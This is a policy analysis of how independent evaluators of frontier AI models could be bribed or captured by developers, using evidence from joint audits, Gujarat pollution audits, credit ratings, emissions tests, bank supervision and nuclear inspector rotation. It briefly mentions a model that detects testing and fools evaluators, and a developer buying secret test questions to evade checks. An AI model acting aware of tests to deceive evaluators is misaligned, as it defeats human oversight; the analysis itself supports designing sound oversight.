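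### A budget that shrinks as experts are added

If a decision rests on an average of many opinions, adding experts can reduce the total the principal has to pay them. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes) gives the example of a city that will spend between $30 million and $130 million on flood barriers. The amount rises with the average probability that its experts give to a severe flood within five years. Afterwards the city pays each expert for the accuracy of their forecast. A construction company earns five cents on every dollar the city spends, and can promise the experts a share.

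Under this kind of payment, an expert loses almost no money by exaggerating slightly, so even a small bribe moves a forecast a little. Adding experts helps protect the city because each one then has less influence on the average, so the same total bribe shifts the spending less. The company also has to pay the promised share of everything the city spends, including the $30 million it would have spent anyway. With enough experts, the bribes cost more than the extra business is worth.

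In this example, a budget of $100 million is enough to prevent bribery with one expert. With more experts, that figure is divided by their number, so $5 million is enough with twenty and $1 million with a hundred.

An AI regulator would find it hard to copy this. The result requires a decision that changes smoothly with the forecasts. Wüthrich and colleagues show that with a sharp pass mark, no budget can rule out manipulation by experts with a stake in the outcome. A regulator could avoid a sharp pass mark by allowing an AI model fewer users as the average estimate of its risk rises. But the theoretical model also assumes that bribes are proportional to the size of the decision, so it doesn't cover a developer that pays a lump sum for a particular forecast. The payments to experts also depend on seeing whether the event happened, which may take years for an AI hazard.

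The payments also become very small. With a hundred experts and a budget of $1 million, one who forecasts a 90% chance of a flood earns about $5,000 if it comes and $2,000 if it doesn't. Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge that spreading a fixed budget over more experts weakens each expert's incentive to work hard, and a $3,000 difference in pay is far too little to justify carrying out a $1 million inspection of an AI model.

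### Honest evaluators and honest mistakes

So far we have assumed that every evaluator can be corrupted for some price. Suppose instead that each has an independent 20% chance of being incorruptible, and that an honest evaluator wrongly flags 5% of safe models and misses 30% of real hazards. The table compares the decision rules under these assumptions.

| Rule | B* for corruptible evaluators ($ million) | Chance that incorruptible evaluators prevent approval | Safe models blocked | Hazards missed by honest evaluators |
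|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 4 | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Three, any one can block | 12 | 49% | 14% | 3% |
| Three, two must approve | 8 | 10% | 0.7% | 22% |
| Three, one approval is enough | 4 | 0.8% | 0.01% | 66% |

If any one of three evaluators can block approval, there is almost an even chance that approval can't be bought for any sum of money. Under majority rule, that chance is lower than with a single evaluator, because two of the three have to be incorruptible.

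If the developer pays bribes only on approval, a 49% chance of failure isn't enough to deter it, because offering $12 million would still gain it about $19 million on average. But an incorruptible evaluator may report the offer, and a fine of about $40 million for attempted bribery would then make the attempt unprofitable. With a single evaluator, the fine would have to be $184 million.

This protection also causes more false alarms. Three evaluators who can each block approval would stop 14% of safe models, and the thirteen needed to withstand a $50 million stake without rewards would stop 49%. A right of appeal would help where someone can rerun the test.

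Dal Bó suggests a compromise in which a panel can overrule as many dissenters as it has incorruptible members. If two members of a panel of ten are incorruptible, requiring eight approvals makes every corruptible member decisive, as unanimity would, while blocking about 1% of safe models instead of 40%. But the regulator doesn't know how many members are incorruptible. If each member has a 20% chance of being incorruptible, nearly 40% of ten-member panels will have fewer than two.

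These figures hold only if evaluators make their mistakes independently. A model that can tell when it is being tested may fool all three evaluators in the same way, in which case they will miss closer to 30% of hazards than 3%. Evaluators that share a donor have a similar weakness, because a developer that wins over the donor may not need to bribe any of them.

Evaluators may also rely on one another to do the work. In the earlier example, an inspection costs $1 million and finds a hazard one time in five, so a $6 million reward gives a single evaluator a reason to inspect. If three evaluators would find the same hazard and share the reward, each can expect only $400,000, which is less than the inspection costs, so it isn't worthwhile for all three to inspect. Paying each of them the full reward solves the problem but costs three times as much.

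### Joint audits in Denmark and France

Financial auditing offers some evidence on what a second examiner achieves. In a joint audit, two accounting firms examine the same company's accounts and share responsibility for the opinion. The International Federation of Accountants' *Joint Audit The Bottom Line* records that Denmark required joint audits of all listed companies from 1930 to 2005. France has required them since 1984 for listed companies that publish consolidated accounts.

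*Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) used Denmark's abandonment of mandatory joint audits to measure what the second auditor added. It compared audit fees and abnormal accruals at listed non-financial companies from 2002 to 2010. Abnormal accruals are parts of reported profit that a company's cash flow and normal business do not explain, and researchers treat them as a possible sign of manipulated accounts. Joint audits were associated with higher fees but had no statistically significant link with abnormal accruals.

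This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that a second evaluator is useless against bribery. Abnormal accruals are an indirect measure of audit quality, and most differences in them have nothing to do with corruption. Companies also pay both of their auditors, and Kofman and Lawarrée propose rewarding one auditor for exposing the other, which joint audits don't normally do. The Danish result is better evidence about the effect of adding a second evaluator without changing anyone's incentives.

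Auditors may even become less independent when they work in pairs. El Hamdi's thesis on joint audits cites a 2014 theoretical argument by Deng and colleagues that each audit firm may leave the work to the other, and that companies may shop around for a favourable opinion.

How the two firms divide the work may explain part of the Danish experience. *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, published by the French audit regulator H2A, cites research by Olivier Marnet of the University of Southampton, who noted that Danish law had no specific rule on that division. A regulator that hired two AI evaluators would face the same question. If the evaluators split the tests, the second adds little to the cost, but a developer that wants to hide a particular finding would still need to bribe only one of them.

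## Does it matter who assigns the evaluator?

Companies in Denmark and France chose both of their auditors, so the second had as much reason as the first to keep the client happy. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that took this choice away from companies. The experiment is probably the best available evidence on how hiring arrangements affect an outside examiner's honesty.

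### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure what came out of the chimneys and drains. The court that created the system foresaw a conflict of interest, so it limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

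These safeguards achieved little. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. An auditor charging 10,000 can't have been taking all the measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer report on the trial, adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

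The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For about half of them, chosen at random, the rules changed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
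3. Engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old rules, compared with about 5% under the new ones.

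Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where it would be hard to replace the existing evaluators but much easier to change how they get their work.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping those readings shrinks the estimate by a third to a half.

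Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator seldom punished small violations severely. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, compared with over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest AI evaluation would have less effect under the White House Accord, which sets no penalty for ignoring the report.

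The researchers also doubled the number of government inspections at some plants, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

Gujarat's regulator approved the audit reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither officials nor auditors can influence who examines which factory. Factories pay a fixed price for the audit.

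### Why the parts are hard to separate

The trial introduced all four changes together, and its sample was too small to test each one separately, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. But when pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the other plants, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. There is also tentative evidence that auditors whose work had recently been back-checked became more accurate even at plants outside the scheme.

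Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory. Back-checks would do little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

Back-checks and a well-paid job reinforce each other because the formula for the capture threshold multiplies p, which back-checks raise, by L, which a well-paid job raises. In the running example, raising p from 10% to 20% adds $4 million to the price of silence when L is $20 million, and $8 million when L is $40 million. Random assignment instead removes a way for the developer to pay the evaluator.

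### Future contracts as payment

Suppose the evaluator in the running example makes a profit of $2 million a year from a contract with the developer, and values next year's dollar at 90 cents today (a discount factor of 0.9). If the contract continues indefinitely, the future profits are worth

2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $18 million.

A benefit of $2 million is enough to keep the evaluator quiet about the break-ins, and the prospect of renewal is worth nine times that to the evaluator. The developer needs an evaluator every year anyway, so renewing the contract costs it nothing extra.

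If an honest report would certainly end the contract, r is minus $18 million and B* is minus $32 million, so the developer doesn't need to offer a bribe. A bribe is also unnecessary if the evaluator believes that an honest report makes losing the contract at least 11 percentage points more likely, because 11% of $18 million is about $2 million.

Random assignment removes this payment because the developer no longer decides who gets next year's work. The evaluator still values that work and would lose it if caught hiding a hazard, but an honest report no longer puts it at risk. This returns r to zero and B* to $4 million, the price of buying silence with cash or with favours that work no better than cash.

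A developer that can reject a randomly assigned evaluator regains some control over who evaluates it. Suppose three of ten evaluators are lenient, and the developer knows which. Its chance of drawing a lenient one is 30%. This rises to 53% if it can reject one evaluator and draw again, and to 71% if it can reject two. Strict evaluators would also notice that they were losing work. OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff is a veto of this kind, though it also serves legitimate purposes such as security. A fund or regulator could let developers object on such grounds but decide for itself whether each objection was justified.

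### Does a random draw make bribes more expensive?

A developer facing a random draw from ten evaluators can wait for the draw and bribe only the one selected, so the bribe still costs $4 million. The total rises to $40 million only if the developer has to pay all ten in full before the draw.

It could also make deals in advance for much less than $40 million. An evaluator with a one-in-ten chance of being drawn has only that chance of having to hide anything, so it might accept a tenth of the usual price. Ten such deals would again cost $4 million. The $40 million figure applies to favours that take time and must be paid for in full beforehand, such as years of donations. Even that is less than the $50 million the report is worth.

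The better protection is that an evaluator may expose the bribery. If a developer approaches all ten evaluators before the draw, and each has a separate 10% chance of exposing the offer, the developer gets caught 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Its 35% chance of a $50 million report is worth about $17 million, which would justify spending $4 million on bribes but not $40 million. A fine of about $21 million for attempted bribery would make even the $4 million unprofitable. A developer that waits for the draw approaches only one evaluator and gets caught 10% of the time, so deterring it would take a fine of more than $400 million.

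Choosing the evaluator at random adds little to the cash a developer would need to bribe it, unless the developer has no time to act after the draw. An unannounced factory visit can leave no time, but a frontier AI evaluation takes weeks or months, and the developer has to let the evaluator in. The main benefit of random assignment is that the developer no longer controls who gets future contracts.

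### When customers can shop around

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the effect of a third agency, Fitch, becoming a serious competitor. The two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. This is the opposite of how competition usually affects quality, though something else may have changed at the same time.

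A 2012 article by Jiang, Stanford and Xie examined whether who pays for a bond rating affects it. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison by Strobl and Xia, who also found a gap between the ratings of an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The gap was wider where the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

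In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed a far larger set of examinations, 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage can't compete by charging less. But most garages also do repairs, and servicing a single car can bring in more than $2,000 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

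Each additional competitor within about two city blocks raised a garage's pass rate by slightly less than a tenth of a percentage point, so about one more car passed for every hundred that should have failed. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had competitors nearby, so the cause seems to be competition for customers. Competition increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones.

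The effect in New York is small, perhaps because most garages there already had plenty of competition. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied more than 50 local markets in Chile, about half of which had only one inspection company. The government decides how many companies may operate in each market, and it added competitors in 13 of them. Using more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, the study found that a new competitor raised the pass rate at existing companies by nearly 10 percentage points. The increase was largest where there had been only one company, and it began about six months before the new competitor opened. Local air pollution rose by about 20%.

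These results help with the question that the Gujarat trial left open. New York's garages were lenient even though the state fixed their fee, so a fixed fee doesn't prevent leniency when customers can go elsewhere. In Chile, drivers paid for their own inspections in every market, but companies without a local competitor failed more cars. Who chooses the examiner therefore seems to matter more than who pays, at least when the examiner can't change the price. The effect may well be stronger in AI, because an evaluator that loses one developer may lose much of its income, while a garage that loses one driver loses very little.

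Barahona and colleagues recommend either awarding each market to a single company by competitive bidding, or assigning drivers to stations and charging those who want to switch. Their findings are a warning for Connecticut, where up to five IVOs could compete for the same few developers. More evaluators would be useful for many reasons, but if developers continue to choose among them, each new one gives the others more reason to be lenient.

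### Assignment by a regulator

In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. South Korea was at least a partial exception. Its financial regulator had long been able to designate the auditor of certain companies, such as those in financial trouble or with a record of accounting violations. In a 2009 study, Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi found smaller abnormal accruals, a possible sign of more honest accounts, at companies with designated auditors than at companies that chose their own. But an auditor sent to a troubled company probably expects closer scrutiny than usual, so designation may not explain the whole difference.

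South Korea extended the practice in a reform that took effect in 2018. Most listed companies can now choose their own auditor for six years, then the regulator designates one for the next three. Because the regulator doesn't have to use a lottery, it can match a large bank with a firm big enough to audit it. That discretion is useful when examiners differ in skill, but it gives companies a reason to lobby the officials who make the match.

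The United States came close to something similar for credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. In May 2010, the Senate voted for a proposal by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker to have a board choose which agency gave a structured security (a bond built from a bundle of loans) its first rating. The final Dodd–Frank Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The Commission published its study in 2012 and never set up the board.

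One drawback of assignment is that evaluators no longer win work by being good. A developer that wants to find its model's faults would choose the most skilled evaluator, but a lottery would often give it a different one. Whoever assigns the work therefore has to judge quality, for example by dropping evaluators that miss hazards a back-check finds. Gujarat could do this because the back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, but AI evaluators would be harder to compare.

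### A common fund for AI evaluation

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an arrangement for AI much like Gujarat's. Developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose the evaluators and pay them. At 2025 levels, a contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would be $10 million to $50 million for a large developer, in the same range as the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the criteria for evaluators and give them a protected way to report interference. Anthropic says it would prefer this kind of industry pool.

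Such a fund would remove the $18 million payment only if developers could not withdraw from it. Suppose five developers contribute equally, and one signals that it will leave after a harsh report. If the evaluator's profits from the fund then fall by a fifth, it loses $3.6 million, still more than the $2 million that would be enough to keep it quiet. Contributions would therefore have to be compulsory, or fixed many years in advance. The fund's managers would also need protection, because a developer that could influence them would not need to influence the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money and bring the founding members together, which would start the fund quickly but would be a poor way to govern it permanently.

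*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the people who check an AI company are "neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it". Paying the evaluator from a fund meets the first condition. The evaluator would still depend on the developer for access, unless the law or the fund's terms required the developer to admit whomever the fund sent.

A harder problem is the small number of evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the trial, and any of them could measure the emissions of almost any plant. There appears to be no reliable count of organisations qualified to evaluate frontier AI models, but only a handful do so regularly, and they specialise. SecureBio, for example, focuses on biological risks, and Goodfire on the inner workings of models. A draw for a particular test might have only one or two candidates. With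 two, a developer could court both in advance for $8 million. It would also be assigned each of them every second year on average, often enough for each side to expect the other to keep a corrupt promise.

The fund could reduce this problem by drawing individual experts from a common list, which would contain many more names than a list of organisations, although the experts' employers might still want to please a developer. It could also make assignments longer, as Duflo and colleagues suggest where an examiner needs time to get to know a client, as METR did during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Where only one organisation has the necessary skill, the fund could appoint it directly, as Chile does in its smaller inspection markets. This still prevents the developer from shopping around for an evaluator, but it gives up the protection of a second one.

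In the longer run, good pay should attract more evaluators. The fee in Gujarat was close to twice what factories had been paying, and more auditors applied than the trial needed. The results from Chile suggest that developers should lose the choice of evaluator before anyone tries to increase the number of evaluators, because newcomers that have to win clients from established competitors may do so by being lenient.

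### Random evaluators and random questions

Choosing the evaluator at random is different from choosing the test questions at random. Random questions are meant to stop developers from training their models for a known test and neglecting everything else. Truong, Wang and colleagues prove in *Strategic Evaluation* that no fixed, published set of tasks can prevent this if it leaves out anything that matters to society.

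Their remedy is to draw the tasks at random from a collection the developer cannot see. The developer then does best by improving its model on every task it thinks might come up. These may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because the developer doesn't know what the evaluator has missed. A developer facing a secret safety test would therefore have a reason to fix weaknesses the evaluator didn't know about.

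The advantage fades as the developer learns from each round what the evaluator tends to ask. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds, and there are N possible tasks in all, the limit that Truong and colleagues put on the resulting harm grows in proportion to

kt/(kt + N).

With 400 possible tasks and one revealed per round, the limit reaches 11% of its maximum after 50 rounds. With 32 revealed per round, it reaches 80%. But a score based on one task is mostly luck, so an evaluator that reveals very little also learns little about the model. Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep finding and filling gaps in their collection, since a developer gains less from learning old questions if the new ones are different. They acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to check and reduce accountability to the public.

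Secret questions also give a corrupt evaluator something new to sell. In the running example, the evaluator has to leave six successful break-ins out of its report, and someone may find the logs. If it sells the developer the questions beforehand, the developer can train the model to fail those particular tests, leaving no break-ins to hide. The report will then accurately record the test, and a back-check that uses the same questions will produce the same result.

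## Should evaluators be rotated, and how often?

An evaluator that hides a hazard for a developer, or sells it the secret test questions, can't sue if the developer then refuses to pay. The developer keeps its promise mainly because it expects to need the same evaluator again. Rotation weakens that expectation, so the developer has less reason to pay and the evaluator has less reason to trust the developer.

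### How much will a developer pay on trust?

Suppose the developer has a hazard to hide every year. A clean report is worth V to the developer, which pays the evaluator a bribe of b after the report is out. If the developer fails to pay, the evaluator never helps it again. Each year, rotation permanently separates the two with probability q, and a dollar next year is worth d dollars today.

By paying, the developer keeps the chance of gaining V − b next year, which is worth d(1 − q)(V − b) today. The same gain a year later is worth [d(1 − q)]²(V − b), and so on. If all these future gains add up to less than b, the developer will take the clean report and keep its money. Writing x for d(1 − q), it pays only if

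b ≤ (V − b) × x/(1 − x),

which simplifies to b ≤ xV. The largest bribe it will honour is therefore

d(1 − q)V.

In the running example, d is 0.9 and V is $50 million, so without rotation the developer would honour a bribe of up to $45 million. An even chance of separation each year halves this limit to $22.5 million. The limit falls below the $4 million needed to buy the evaluator's silence only if q, the annual chance of separation, exceeds 91%, which means a new evaluator almost every year. If the report were worth only $5 million, q would need to be just over 11%, and the average engagement could last nearly nine years. Rotation therefore works reasonably well against favours over minor findings but is weak when a valuable model depends on the report.

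The evaluator could ask for the money first, but it might then report the hazard anyway. To prevent this, the developer has to make the future payments more attractive. With an even chance of separation, the price rises from $4 million to $8.9 million, which the developer can easily afford. The deal again fails only when q exceeds 91%.

Rotation looks somewhat better if hazards are rare. If the developer has something to hide in only one year out of five, it loses less by breaking its word, so a separation probability of about two-thirds is enough. That still means changing evaluators every 18 months on average.

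### The next evaluator is watching

The analysis so far assumes that a developer that cheats one evaluator faces no consequences with the next. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, study a firm that stays in business indefinitely while each expert who examines it serves only once. This is the fastest possible rotation, and according to the formula it should prevent all bribery.

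Secret payments fail in the model. The next expert can't see whether the firm paid the last one, so the firm loses nothing by breaking its promise to pay, and every expert knows this. But later experts can see whether the firm hires those who filed favourable reports, and if it stops doing so, they will stop cooperating. Nobody has to propose anything, so there is no agreement for an investigator to find.

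If there is a hazard to hide every year and the evidence is always easy to hide, the largest reward the firm can credibly promise is dV. In the running example that is $45 million, the same as without rotation. If a hazard turns up one year in five, the largest credible reward drops to $9 million, because the firm has to reward every favourable report, including those from experts who found nothing. That is still more than twice the $4 million needed.

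Departing experts could also revive secret bribes by telling their successors whether the firm had paid. De Chiara and Schwarz show that this works only if passing on the message has no downside for the sender, and they think it usually has one, since a leak could damage the sender's reputation. This is less reassuring in AI evaluation, where many of the people involved know one another and can talk privately with little risk.

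Their remedy is to forbid the firm to hire experts who reported nothing unfavourable. An expert who exposed a hazard could still take a job there, since the job could hardly be a reward for silence. For AI, the rule would also bar many honest evaluators who found nothing unfavourable because the model was safe. And a developer can reward evaluators in other visible ways, above all by giving them access.

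*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) treats capture as a result of repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group. The principal can design rules that prevent the two from colluding, but this gets more expensive over time. According to De Chiara and Schwarz's summary, the regulated firm's equilibrium output moves further from the efficient level as this happens. An older agency can therefore regulate badly even if nobody in it takes a bribe.

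Martimort also partly explains why side payments are wasteful, which most models of collusion assume. If the waste depends on the relationship, the transfer efficiency t probably rises as the two sides learn whom to trust and which favours are safe. Suppose, with invented percentages, that t rose from 25% to 75% over several years. The price of silence in the running example would fall from $8 million to $2.7 million, and a new evaluator would bring it back to $8 million. Rotation could therefore help even when it doesn't break up a deal.

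### What happens when auditors change

American accounting firms have rotated the partner in charge of an audit since the 1970s. After Enron, the limit on a partner's time with a client fell from seven years to five, and the partner must then spend five years away from that client. The firm can stay indefinitely. Since 2016, the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow extensions. The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, considered a similar rule in 2011 but dropped it after companies and auditors objected and the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid it.

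The best evidence on partner rotation comes from the regulator's own data. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, followed 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, through 3,852 changes of partner. They compared abnormal accruals, corrections to past accounts, inspectors' criticisms and several other signs of quality across the five years of a partner's term. On average, quality did not decline during the term and a new partner brought little improvement, except that companies announced more corrections in the two years after a change. The sample was large enough to detect a yearly change in accruals of less than a tenth of a percent of the client's assets. The 2021 published version of the paper has the same conclusion.

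This is a disappointing result for rotation, but every partner in the study worked under a five-year limit, so the data can't show how well a partner would perform in year fifteen. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for quality to slip, in which case the limit is working.

The study also examined 431 changes of audit firm. In its first year, the new firm charged much less and worked many more hours. It was more likely than usual to report a serious weakness in the client's controls, but inspectors were also more likely to find fault with its audit. A new auditor may well notice more problems and also make more mistakes. But the change of firm may not explain these differences, because companies in trouble are among those that change auditors.

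A 2014 study by Lennox, Wu and Zhang is more favourable to rotation. It found that auditors in China required more corrections to clients' accounts in the years immediately before and after a compulsory change of partner. The earlier increase suggests that partners become stricter when they know someone else will soon read their files. The prospect of a successor could similarly deter an AI evaluator from hiding problems. If a successor had a 30% chance of finding a suppressed hazard, on top of the existing 10% chance of exposure, the detection probability would rise to 37% and the price of silence from $4 million to $14.8 million. That is a bigger gain than rotation achieves by breaking up trust, but it requires the successor to see the old logs.

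New inspectors may also pay more attention. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new restaurant inspector in Florida reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after allowing for differences in strictness. They ruled out capture as the cause. Restaurants had also learned what each inspector cared about and cleaned up accordingly, as a developer might learn which tests an evaluator likes to run.

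Rotation does little if the client chooses the replacement, as happened under Gujarat's old three-year limit on auditors.

### Banks examined in turn

In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks. A 1994 law introduced this rotation to spare banks two examinations in the same year. Each turn lasts 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size, and banks can't choose the timing. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the rotation to compare how state and federal supervisors treated the same bank between 1996 and 2010. Both rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure).

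Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed this by raising them more often. The gap was widest in the rating of management, which leaves the most room for judgement, and it grew when the local economy was weak. The gap also seems to have done harm, since states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal supervisors had more bank failures, and a wide gap at a bank made it more likely to get into serious trouble later.

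Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that corruption, including the hope of a job at a bank, made state supervisors lenient. The supervisors seem to have been lenient because they worried about local unemployment and had less money and fewer skilled staff. A 2012 draft of the paper had attributed some of the differences between states to capture by the industry.

The study also found that supervision became significantly more lenient when federal and state supervisors began taking turns instead of both watching a bank all the time. If a strict evaluator and a lenient one alternate, the lenient one can undo some of the strict one's work, so a regulator that already has a strict evaluator may be worse off if it rotates that evaluator out.

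Banks also reacted before the supervisors rotated. Some of the changes that federal supervisors brought about, such as higher reported loan losses, began shortly before the federal supervisors' turn. An AI developer has more freedom than a bank to plan around a known date, and could hold back a worrying model until the lenient evaluator's year.

### How long should a tour last?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978 and has repeatedly changed how long they can stay at one plant. They closely resemble embedded AI evaluators, except that the plant's owner can't send them away. According to *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), the NRC raised the limit from three years to five in 1981, removed it in 1984, restored it at five in 1988, and was about to try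 seven. In September 2025 it raised the limit to ten years (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*).

Most of these changes had little to do with objectivity. The NRC estimated in 1983 that each move cost an inspector about $7,700, and many quit. The seven-year trial began as a way to save $1.75 million. The latest extension came about because people did not want to uproot themselves every seven years, a difficulty that *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) describes. Callan credits the five-year limit with helping to keep inspectors objective but offers no measurement. The limit may seldom have applied, since in November 1997 junior inspectors had been at their plants for an average of only 1.4 years and senior inspectors for 2.1.

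Congress's auditors found in 1983 that an inspector needed one to two years to get to know a nuclear plant. An inspector who needs two years is fully effective for only a third of a three-year tour, three-fifths of a five-year tour and four-fifths of a ten-year tour. An AI developer's systems are also hard to learn, and they change faster than a reactor, so some of an evaluator's knowledge will be out of date before the tour ends.

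Suppose an AI evaluator finds 50% of hazards in its first year with a developer and 70% in each later year. If the developer's evaluator is replaced every five years, evaluators find 66% of hazards on average. With the 91% yearly turnover that would stop a $4 million bribe, they find about 52%. The higher turnover would protect the public against bribery, but evaluators would miss many hazards that a more experienced evaluator would have found and honestly reported.

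Some American bank regulators set shorter terms than the NRC. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) require the officials who manage the supervision of large banks to rotate every five years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has no such rule for its case managers. After two large banks failed in 2023, *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, recommended that the FDIC adopt one. The FDIC disagreed, and Banking Dive reported that GAO repeated the recommendation in June 2026.

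Close acquaintance between supervisors and banks is a plausible danger, but the two bank failures are weak evidence for rotation. The Federal Reserve supervised one of the banks, Silicon Valley Bank, and GAO blames some of the delay in acting against it on gaps in the Federal Reserve's rules.

| Examiner | Longest stay | What rotates |
|---|---|---|
| Resident nuclear inspector, US | 10 years | The person |
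| Manager of large-bank supervision, Federal Reserve and OCC | 5 years | The person |
| Large-bank case manager, FDIC | No limit | – |
| Audit partner, US | 5 years, then 5 away | The person |
| Audit firm, EU | 10 years, with extensions | The organisation |

The NRC also relies on other measures. Its *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), which covers inspectors at nuclear fuel plants, provides for a handover of about three months and normally forbids a transfer in the first four years. Inspectors also spend at least a week each year at another site, where they can see how others work differently. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, managers watch each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable, and assess the inspector's objectivity in the annual review. Gipper and colleagues found signs that large audit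 firms voluntarily arrange a similar handover for big clients, with the next partner working alongside the departing one before taking over.

### People or organisations, fixed dates or random ones

Every limit in the table except the European one requires individuals to rotate but lets their organisation stay. Rotating individuals breaks up friendships and makes it harder for someone to wait for a job offer, but it doesn't affect a deal between the developer and the evaluator's employer. If METR replaced all six of its people at Anthropic, it would still depend on Anthropic for access.

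Rotating organisations would deal with that, but there are too few of them. If N evaluators take yearly turns, each returns after N years, and the largest bribe the developer will honour is dᴺV. That is still $36 million with three evaluators, and it takes 24 to bring it below $4 million. If the evaluator were drawn at random each year, it would take 104, because the developer may get the same evaluator again the following year.

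A fixed term has an advantage over random timing because both sides know which year is the last. In that year, the developer has no future dealings with the evaluator to protect, so it won't pay a promised bribe. The evaluator foresees this and reports honestly. That leaves the developer with no corrupt dealings to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning rules out bribery in every earlier year. If the term ends at random, after three years on average, neither side knows which year is the last, and the developer will honour a bribe of up to $30 million.

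It would be unwise to rely on a fixed end date to prevent collusion. If each side thinks the other might keep its word a little longer, a deal can survive for most of the term, and the prospect of a job afterwards can give the evaluator a reason to keep to it until the end. But a fixed date also makes a proper handover possible. The NRC limits its resident inspectors' tours to a known maximum but keeps the inspections unpredictable, telling residents at fuel plants to avoid any pattern in their night and weekend visits. An embedded AI evaluator could likewise serve a fixed term but choose without notice which training run or safety test to examine.

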